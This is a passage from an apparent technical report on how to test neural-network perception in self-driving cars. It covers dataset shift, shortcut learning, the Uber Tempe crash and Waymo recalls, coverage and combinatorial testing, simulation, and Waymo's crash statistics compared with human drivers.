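| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |

With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance explains a difference in accuracy of about one percentage point at most. Years of tuning on the old test set are also an unlikely cause of the drop, because the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the newer ones, which had the most opportunity to fit the old images, lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

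They had tried to prevent such a difference by measuring how many workers agreed that each picture showed the labelled object, then matching the new set to the old one on this score. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per picture, a confusing photograph sometimes gets a high score by luck. The pool of Flickr candidates probably contained more confusing pictures than ImageNet did, so more of these lucky ones entered the new set. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers, the average agreement was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so even this careful attempt to copy a test set had produced a noticeably different mixture of images. Correcting for the flaw left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained.

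Other experiments changed the pictures on purpose. To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to the ImageNet test pictures, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a widely used network, got about 76% of the clean pictures right but only about 39% of the altered ones. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated and moved three-dimensional models of familiar objects in front of a virtual camera. A network that recognised the objects in their usual positions misclassified 97% of the poses. A self-driving car may well come across objects in unusual positions, such as an overturned bus.

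In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tested several changes at once. They randomized backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints so that a network could not succeed by using the background or a typical camera angle. Online workers took the pictures with a phone app. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 categories, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Networks performed 40–45% worse than on other tests.

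At least part of that drop may have another cause. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet scenes often contain several. A network that labels a picture of a teapot "table" may have recognised a table that is also in the picture.

Newer models have closed much of the gap. Perception Encoder, which Bolya and colleagues at Meta trained on billions of captioned pictures and released in 2025, scores 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on the re-collected version and 88.2% on ObjectNet, so ObjectNet is no longer the harder test for it. Under the trend that Recht and colleagues found in 2019, a model with that ImageNet score would get only about 75% on the re-collected version.

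This progress supports only limited conclusions about cars. A training set of billions of pictures includes far more odd angles and backgrounds, so the test pictures differ less from the training pictures. The largest Perception Encoder also has about 250 times as many weights as SMIRK's detector, which has to process ten images a second in a car. ObjectNet contains household objects such as chairs and teapots, photographed indoors. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023), which introduces a harder test set, also warns that success on hard pictures does not guarantee success on easy ones.

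### Learning the shirt instead of the person

Some networks do badly under distribution shift because they learned a rule that works only on the training images. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Koopman's example of a car trained on volunteers in orange safety shirts shows how it can happen.

Suppose the network adds 3 points for an orange patch and 1 point for a human outline, and reports a pedestrian when the total is above 2. The test volunteers all wear orange shirts and score 4, so the network detects every one of them. It misses a woman in a grey coat, who scores 1, and reports a traffic cone, which scores 3, as a pedestrian.

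Training changes a network's weights only to reduce errors on the training images. If every volunteer in those images wears orange and nothing else is orange, a network that detects orange instead of people makes no errors, so training does not correct it. Orange is also a simpler pattern than a human outline, which varies with posture and clothing, so the network can learn it sooner.

If a network is trained on pictures of volunteers wearing orange and learns to detect only people in orange, it would score perfectly on new test pictures of the same volunteers in the same clothes. But on a real street where 2% of people wear orange, it would miss the other 98%.

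To expose the shortcut, testers have to separate the two cues, for instance by filming the same volunteers in grey coats and hanging orange shirts on a fence. ObjectNet uses the same principle for backgrounds and viewpoints. But testers need to suspect a cue before they can vary it. Koopman, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, also imagined a car trained in summer, when nobody wore a hat. The people planning those recordings would have had no reason to include hats.

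### The death in Tempe

Failures on the road rarely come from the perception network alone. When a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian for the first time, errors in perception, in predicting where objects would go and in planning the car's response all contributed.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was on its second lap of an established test route in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

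| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Moving along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
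| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alarm and begins to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 110 metres away. At the strongest braking the software allowed, the car could have stopped in about 40 metres. The perception error was that the software never labelled her a pedestrian and kept changing the label it gave her.

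A prediction rule made this much worse by discarding the object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. The software therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. It also did not, by default, expect a pedestrian away from a crosswalk to cross. The NTSB report, quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, described the design as lacking "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

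The planning software then delayed braking because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. They relied on the operator to take over, but she was watching a television show on her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This shows that the engineers fixed the fault they had found. It is much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual scenes, because the engineers already knew what it had to recognise in this one.

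### School buses, floods and roadworks

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far more than Uber's test cars. Most of Waymo's documented failures in 2025 and 2026 involved planning at least as much as perception. In most US states, drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus, then drove past it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

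Waymo gave the cause in a recall notice that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The new version sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on. The perception network had worked correctly, since the car had first yielded to the bus. Because the update had changed the system, the many miles driven before it were poor evidence about the new behaviour.

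Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this fault over about seven weeks. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the company's chief safety officer put school-bus encounters at thousands a week. Even if there were only 2,000 a week, the citations would be fewer than one per thousand encounters. A system that failed at that rate would complete a test of 300 encounters without an error about three times in four. The true failure rate was probably higher, because police do not learn of every violation.

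By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars, but violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026, in which the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. This time a human made the perception error, and the car's designers had let the worker's answer override the car's decision to stop.

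On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be impassable, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists the defect as slowing without stopping. This is a planning error because the car had detected the water.

Failures at freeway roadworks are harder to classify. Six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day Waymo restricted freeway driving. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes the incidents to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, and the wording does not show how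 many cars made each.

At the time, Waymo said its cars passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Thirteen wrong entries among several hundred thousand passes is a very low average failure rate. But the total number of passes does not separate freeways from city streets, and seven of the failures happened on one day. A low average over all roadworks can hide a high rate on the few that look different, as the 1% error did in the snow example.

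### Whether rare situations ever run out

Many engineers conclude from such cases that testing will never cover everything a car meets on the road. Each kind of rare situation hardly matters on its own, but there are so many kinds that a car keeps meeting new ones. Matthieu Roy, a dependability engineer quoted in IEEE Spectrum, thought it would be too difficult to test a car for every scenario, such as an explosion or a plane crashing in front of it.

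The strength of this argument depends on how the rare situations are distributed. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of rare situation, and each occurs once in 100 million miles on average. A car then meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. After 100 million miles of testing, about 37% of the kinds have still not appeared, and a new one appears about every 2,700 miles. But after a billion miles, only four or five kinds remain unseen, and a new one appears about every 22 million miles.

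Now suppose there are 10 million kinds of rare situation, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. The car still meets a rare situation every 1,000 miles, but after a billion miles of testing, about 90% of the kinds have never appeared. A new kind turns up every 1,100 miles, so the test has hardly reduced how often the car meets one, a pattern engineers call a heavy tail.

Software can handle a new kind of situation safely. For example, a car that has never encountered a camel only has to recognise that something large is in the road. If the software safely handled 999 of every 1,000 new kinds of situation, the car in the second example would fail about once in 1.1 million miles. The argument therefore shows that no list of test situations can be complete, but not that the failure rate must be high.

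### Limits, monitoring and repair as a reply

Developers also reply that they need not foresee every situation if they can limit the harm from the ones they miss. They can keep the car out of conditions it handles badly, watch the fleet for new problems, and repair the software quickly. In the school-bus case, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September 2025, and all the cars had new software eight weeks later. No collision had resulted from the fault. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its investigation that October, so it covered about 16 million miles between the first event and the end of the repair.

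The later record is less favourable. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the school-bus repair was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

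The construction-zone repair was also insufficient. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, after updating its software to recognise these zones better and give them more priority. In the autumn, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

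A limit works better when the car can tell in advance that it is about to break it. A freeway is on the map, so a ban on freeways is easy to enforce. Floods are harder to predict. On the day of the April incident, Waymo began to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooded high-speed roads, but in May it paused service in Atlanta after several of its cars ran into floodwater. School buses are an intermediate case, because they run at known hours. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at those times. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman reports that the company refused, and he asks what evidence should oblige a company to stop while it works on a repair.

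Limits, monitoring and repair reduce harm, especially if the company stops driving in the affected conditions until it has tested the repair. But they cannot bound the harm from the first failure.

### How a tester can check the sample

A tester cannot establish that a sample is representative just by looking at its images, because the missing kinds of image are not in it. The most reliable way to get a representative sample is to choose images at random from recordings of actual use. Such a sample includes hats, floods and oddities in roughly their real proportions, without anyone having to list them. Developers can make the recordings before release by driving the cars with a human at the wheel. The sample then represents only the roads and period recorded, not the next city, the next winter, or freeways if the cars have driven only on streets.

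If the test images already exist, testers can compare them with new recordings from the road by training a second network to guess which collection each image came from, then trying it on images it has not seen. If it is right clearly more than half the time, the collections differ. A result near 50% is less informative. If one in 10,000 road images shows something that never occurs in the test set, and the collections are otherwise alike, even the best possible guesser would be right only 50.005% of the time.

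The exact mixture of conditions matters less if testers set the same limit on the failure rate in each condition, such as snow, fog or darkness. A network that meets the limit in each of ten conditions also meets it for any mixture of the ten. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in all ten, testers need about 53,000 random images per condition without a failure, or 530,000 altogether. One random test of a fixed mixture would need about 30,000 for the same limit and confidence. The results do not cover conditions outside the ten, or snow on the road that is unlike the snow in the test.

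Testers can also estimate the chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind they have not yet seen. They sort the unusual events in a random sample of recordings into kinds, then divide the number of kinds that occurred exactly once by the total number of unusual events. If 2,000 kinds occurred once among 10,000 events, the chance is about 20%. This formula, the Good–Turing estimate, helps to distinguish the two examples of rare situations above. After a billion miles, almost every kind in the first example would have occurred several times, while most of the kinds observed in the second would have occurred only once. The estimate depends on how finely testers sort the events, since a man in a dinosaur costume may count as a new kind or as another pedestrian in odd clothes.

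All these checks require access to the developer's recordings, and the developer has an interest in the result. Koopman wanted car companies to explain to an independent agency why their training and test data represented the conditions in which the cars would drive. California has asked Waymo for something similar in one area. Before the company's driverless cars can return to the state's freeways, it has to provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

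## Whether well-chosen tests can replace exhaustive ones

Randomly chosen recordings give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but nearly all of them show uneventful driving. Testers therefore try to choose a few thousand inputs that reveal as much as millions of random ones. Some choose inputs that activate as much of the network as possible. Others vary the scene systematically, test every version of a small change, or search for accidents in a simulator.

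### Counting the neurons that tests switch on

Aviation's measures of code coverage are useless for a neural network because a single image runs all of its code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

The small network from the beginning of this report has six neurons in its middle layers. For the inputs 0 and 1, these neurons output 1, 0 and 1 in one layer and 3, 0 and 8 in the next. With a threshold of 0, this test covers four of the six neurons, or 67%. Another input that switched on the other two would raise coverage to 100%. Coverage also depends on the threshold. Testers usually scale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, which turns 3, 0 and 8 into 0.375, 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the same test covers only three neurons.

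In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues examined, a single random input activated less than 10% of the neurons. Their tool uses the networks' weights to alter ordinary images so that more neurons activate and several networks trained for the same task disagree. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so no human has to label the image. The tool found about one error a second on an ordinary laptop. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

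Pei and colleagues argue that random tests miss unusual combinations, such as a clown's face that activates both a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without any test showing a red nose.

Later studies examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in total. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

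Two other studies had similar results. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with a score for resistance to small changes. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested a coverage measure modelled on aviation's MC/DC. Across 200 test sets, the measure's correlation with the share of adversarial examples was −0.54.

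Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that most work on coverage counts only adversarial examples as faults, although networks also make mistakes on ordinary images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) instead sorted ordinary misclassified images into clusters of similar errors and counted each cluster as one fault. To check that the clusters represented distinct faults, the researchers retrained two networks on part of a cluster. The retrained networks classified about two thirds of the rest of that cluster correctly, but less than a third of the images in other clusters. In random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images, neuron coverage was rarely related to the number of faults found. A black-box measure of how varied the images were did better, but its correlations with the number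 of faults were mostly between 0.25 and 0.39.

Researchers have proposed many refinements, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists well over a dozen. Kim and colleagues found that the score from one of them, NLC, can differ by up to 10.42% when the same tests run in a different order. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and discards any test that would lower the total. Suppose four tests make a neuron output 10, −10, 5 and −5. In that order, the first two give a variance of 100, and NLC discards the others. If 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the variance is 62.5.

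Coverage may still help testers generate varied inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that coverage-guided tests find fewer defects than searches that follow the network's gradients, but that some of the defects they find remain after the network is retrained on the results of those searches. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) reports good results from a measure that accounts for the importance of different parts of the network. But *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier successes came mainly from searching for adversarial examples, not from coverage itself. None of these results justifies treating high coverage as evidence that few faults remain.

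### Combining weather, light and objects

Testers can also describe scenes by a few factors that people understand. Three factors with two values each give eight different scenes, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Weather | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | adult |
| 2 | clear | night | child |
| 3 | rain | day | child |
| 4 | rain | night | adult |

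A detector that misses all children at night fails test 2. One that misses children only on rainy nights passes all four tests.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. But the ten factors form only 45 pairs, each with 16 pairs of values, and 32 tests can cover all 720 pairs of values. One way is to split the factors into two groups of five and give each factor a partner in the other group. A known design covers all pairs of values among the first five factors in 16 tests. If each factor in the second group copies its partner's value, these tests cover every pair of values except those in which partners have different values. Another 16 tests cover the remaining pairs by giving one value to the whole first group and one to the whole second group, in each of the 16 possible combinations.

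Evidence from ordinary software supports this approach. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors were enough to trigger most failures. For example, a fault might appear only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that in thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all failures involved at most six factors. In several studies, testing all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it does not guarantee finding every defect. With ten factors of four values each, covering every combination of six takes at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests, still far fewer than the roughly one million needed for exhaustive testing.

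This finding may not carry over to images. A fault in ordinary software often lies in a branch that depends on a few conditions, whereas a network adds up many small contributions. Suppose SMIRK's detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 in perfect conditions, and the worst value of each of the ten factors lowers the score by 0.06. With seven factors at their worst, the score is 0.48, still above SMIRK's threshold of 0.448. With eight, it is 0.42, and the detector misses the pedestrian. The detector fails on 436 of the 1,048,576 combinations, but each failure needs at least eight factors at their worst, so a test set that covers every combination of values for any six factors could miss them all.

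*TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing of neural networks has so far aimed at variety and coverage, without modelling how changes to an image interact. One way to check whether a smaller set of tests can replace a complete one is to run the complete set and see which failures the smaller set misses. *M³-Test* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images.

A description such as "a child on a rainy night" also fits countless different pictures. If the detector passes on one of them, the failure-free formula shows with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than 95% of such pictures. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of the 32 scenes, testers would need about 300 random images per scene, or 9,600 in total. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) says that testers typically add random tests to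 such designs, because a fault may depend on more factors than the design covers.

### Tests that need no labels

Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for related inputs, so the extra images do not need labels. For example, a car's steering angle should hardly change when the picture of the road becomes slightly darker. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two such tools. DeepTest applies geometric changes to road pictures and checks the predicted steering angle. DeepRoad uses an image-generating network to add rain or snow, which exposed new errors.

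If an original picture and its altered version have the same correct label but the network labels them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. So if the labels differ for 2% of such pairs, the error rates on the original and altered pictures add up to at least 2%. But agreement on every pair sets no upper limit on the error rate, because a detector that misses a woman in a dark coat in both sunshine and rain passes the test.

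Testers also have to choose a relation that holds. Mirroring a picture of a teapot should not change its label, but mirroring a left bend means the car should steer right. Darkening a street scene slightly should not change whether the system detects a pedestrian, but with enough darkening nobody could see the pedestrian.

### Trying every version of a small change

The black-box tool VeriVis applies metamorphic testing exhaustively to one photograph at a time. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried it on ten networks and five commercial image-recognition services. They changed the photographs in 12 ways, including blurring them, covering part of the picture, and altering the contrast.

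Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel picture by up to two degrees either way produces at most 95,496 distinct versions. Changing its brightness produces only 200 in the range tested. VeriVis tests every version and reports any that changes the label or, for a steering network, changes the steering angle too much. For one large image classifier, this took about five seconds per photograph for brightness, 12 minutes for rotation and half an hour for the slowest type of change.

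In tests on ten photographs, VeriVis found an average of about 8,800 rotations and 39 brightness settings per photograph that changed the classifier VGG-16's answer. It found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a gradient-based search. The failures followed no obvious pattern, so a search that moves step by step towards a lower score could easily miss many of them.

Pei and colleagues also report that an average of 31.7% of 100,000 photographs passed, with a range of 28.5% to 34.6% depending on the change. These figures come from one network, MobileNet, and four of the simplest changes, each with at most four versions. MobileNet labelled 70.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, so even these few changes caused many new errors.

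If a photograph passes, VeriVis has proved that no version of the tested change, such as rotation, alters the network's answer. The answer may still be wrong, and the proof covers only computed changes. Tilting a real camera brings new parts of the street into the corners of the picture, and rotating an existing photograph cannot reproduce them.

The number of tests grows quickly when changes are combined. Nine strengths of blur, 200 brightness settings and 400 shifts give 720,000 versions of each photograph. These combinations caused more failures than the results for the separate changes would suggest, which is another reason to doubt that testing factors in pairs is enough for images.

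Testers could extend the result beyond individual photographs by choosing the photographs at random. If 3,000 random photographs from the road all passed the rotation check, testers could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such photographs have any rotation that changes the answer. At 12 minutes per photograph, the checks would take 25 days on the 2017 laptop and less time on newer hardware. The claim would cover far more images than an ordinary test of 3,000 random images, but it would apply only to stability under rotation.

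### Searching a simulator for accidents

The methods described so far test images one at a time, but an accident usually develops over several seconds. Testers can look for accidents by running the complete driving system in a simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

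A search program changes the simulated conditions and measures how close the car comes to an accident, in order to find failures faster than random runs would. If making a pedestrian start walking slightly earlier reduces the gap from three metres to one, the program tries similar starting times. But the search may find only unrealistic accidents, such as one in which a pedestrian appears from nowhere and sprints at the car.

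Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for failures that are also likely. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's movement or a sensor error, and receives a score based on the logarithm of its probability. It receives a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Suppose one crash results from three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and another results from a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The first crash has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and scores higher, because its logarithms add up to −6.9, compared with −11.5 for the second.

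Engineers who find the most likely crash know which fault to fix first, but not the total probability of failure. If that crash has a probability of 1 in a million, a thousand other crashes, each half as likely, would make the total about 500 times higher.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the total by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for this. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After n simulated runs x₁, …, xₙ, the estimate is

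P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on 1 in 10,000 trips, and the car hits the child in 1% of these cases. The probability of a collision is then 1 in a million per trip. In ordinary simulation, testers would need 50 million trips to see about 50 collisions. If they include the child in half of all runs, 10,000 runs are enough. Each collision then counts as only (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate is

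50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million.

The estimate is right on average as long as the simulator can produce every situation that leads to a failure, but testers have to guess well which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in a million trips without the child because of a fault that nobody suspects, which brings the true total to 2 in a million. Only 5,000 of the runs leave the child out, so there is a 99.5% chance that none of them reveals the fault. The testers would then report half the true rate, and the 50 collisions would make their estimate look precise.

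In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) applied the same principle to driving. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then corrected for how rare these are in real traffic. They tested a real car on tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same saving applied to fatal crashes, RAND's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But because the other cars were simulated, the study mainly tested how the car reacted to traffic, not whether its cameras could recognise real vehicles.

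### How far a simulator's own errors matter

Critics object that all these calculations estimate the failure rate in the simulator rather than on the road. The assumed probabilities may be wrong. If children run into the road three times as often as the testers assumed, the collision rate in the example triples. Testers can correct this error afterwards with better traffic data.

Correcting for a network that reacts differently to simulated and real images is harder. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the share of situations in which the simulated car succeeds but the real one fails. If the simulated rate is 1 in a million, showing with 95% confidence that this extra share is also below 1 in a million would take about 3 million real situations, each with a matching simulated run. Testers could use the same number of real situations to test the car directly, so the simulation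 would not reduce the real testing needed.

Engineers can avoid some of this work if they understand why the simulator is accurate. A few well-tested equations describe how a car brakes, and measurements on a track can confirm them. Nobody has comparable equations describing which details of a street scene affect a network. In the model-car camouflage experiments described earlier, the simulator overstated the danger, but understating it would be more harmful and harder to notice.

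Learned simulators, which use a neural network to draw the images, can look more realistic than hand-built ones, but they depend on their training examples. A generator trained without images of wet snow on a camera lens may draw it badly or not at all. Even the generator that Akinwande and colleagues used in 2026 has no formal guarantee connecting its images to those of a real camera.

Simulator errors matter much less when the aim is to find faults. If a simulated car hits a child behind a van, engineers can repeat the scene on a test track with a dummy. If the collision turns out to be a false alarm, they lose an afternoon. If the simulator shows no collision, they have no particular scene to check.

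### Which methods can show that failures are rare

All these methods can find faults, but they differ in what testers may conclude when no fault appears:

| Method | What a test without failures supports |
|---|---|
| High neuron coverage | No limit on the failure rate |
| All pairs of scene factors | Each pair of values has worked in at least one image |
| Metamorphic testing | The network's answers were consistent, but possibly all wrong |
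| VeriVis | No version of the change alters the answer for that photograph |
| Adaptive stress testing | The search found no likely failure, but one may exist |
| Importance sampling | A low failure rate in the simulator, if the runs included the dangerous situations often enough |

Only VeriVis and importance sampling support a definite claim that failures are absent or rare, and neither claim applies directly to the road. To bound the real failure rate, claim (b), testers still need random samples from actual use. They should draw these after using the other methods to find and fix faults, because each round of retraining produces a new network. They must also keep deliberately difficult images separate from the random ones, because a tool that finds one error a second shows that errors exist but not how often a driver would meet them.

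## What hundreds of millions of driverless miles show

Robotaxi companies collect samples from actual use every day. Waymo has the largest record. Its latest figures, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June.

These driverless miles are in effect a very large black-box test of the complete vehicle, including its cameras, radar, laser sensors and planning software. Failures can be identified fairly reliably, since an injury is easier to recognise than a misplaced bounding box in an image.

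### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with 58 for human drivers. The same arithmetic gives the next two rows of the table. All the figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

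| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck may have played a part. But a fleet that averaged 7.75 such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence, Waymo's true rate is at most 7.75/58, or about 13%, of the human rate.

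The expected numbers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The company's researchers counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They also corrected for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, so every 68 reported crashes count as 100. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They did not correct the figures for airbags and serious injuries in this way.

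A fair comparison with human drivers also has to account for location. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles in a city centre and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving in the centre, they should be compared with a human rate of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. Waymo weights the areas of each city this way. It cannot do the same for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

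Waymo publishes its data for others to check and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. But it makes many choices when comparing its cars with human drivers, and it has a stake in the result, so an outside check is valuable.

### The independent study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, covers 2021 to 2024. In that period, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas.

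The main difficulty was that federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, even a parking scrape, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Of the rest, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin.

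The Austin result means very little because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have averaged 1.9 over the same distance. If Waymo had had one crash instead of two, its rate would have been about half the human rate. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in Austin and estimated that its injury crash rate there was 84% below the human benchmark.

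In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, and Teoh and colleagues found about 76% fewer. Part of the difference comes from the areas compared. Waymo drove mostly in the dense city, while the IIHS figures for human drivers also include Oakland and other surrounding places, which probably made the comparison harder for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction despite this, so Waymo's location adjustment cannot be the only reason for its good results.

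The study's weakest point is the judgement about which crashes to count. The researchers counted 64 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars and excluded 308 others as too minor. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so its advantage would disappear only if about 139 of the excluded crashes, or 45%, were ones that human drivers normally report. The federal data record police involvement in 16% of the crashes excluded as too minor, counting all companies. If 16% of Waymo's 308 belonged in the comparison, its crash rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

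### Empty seats, new cars and drunk drivers

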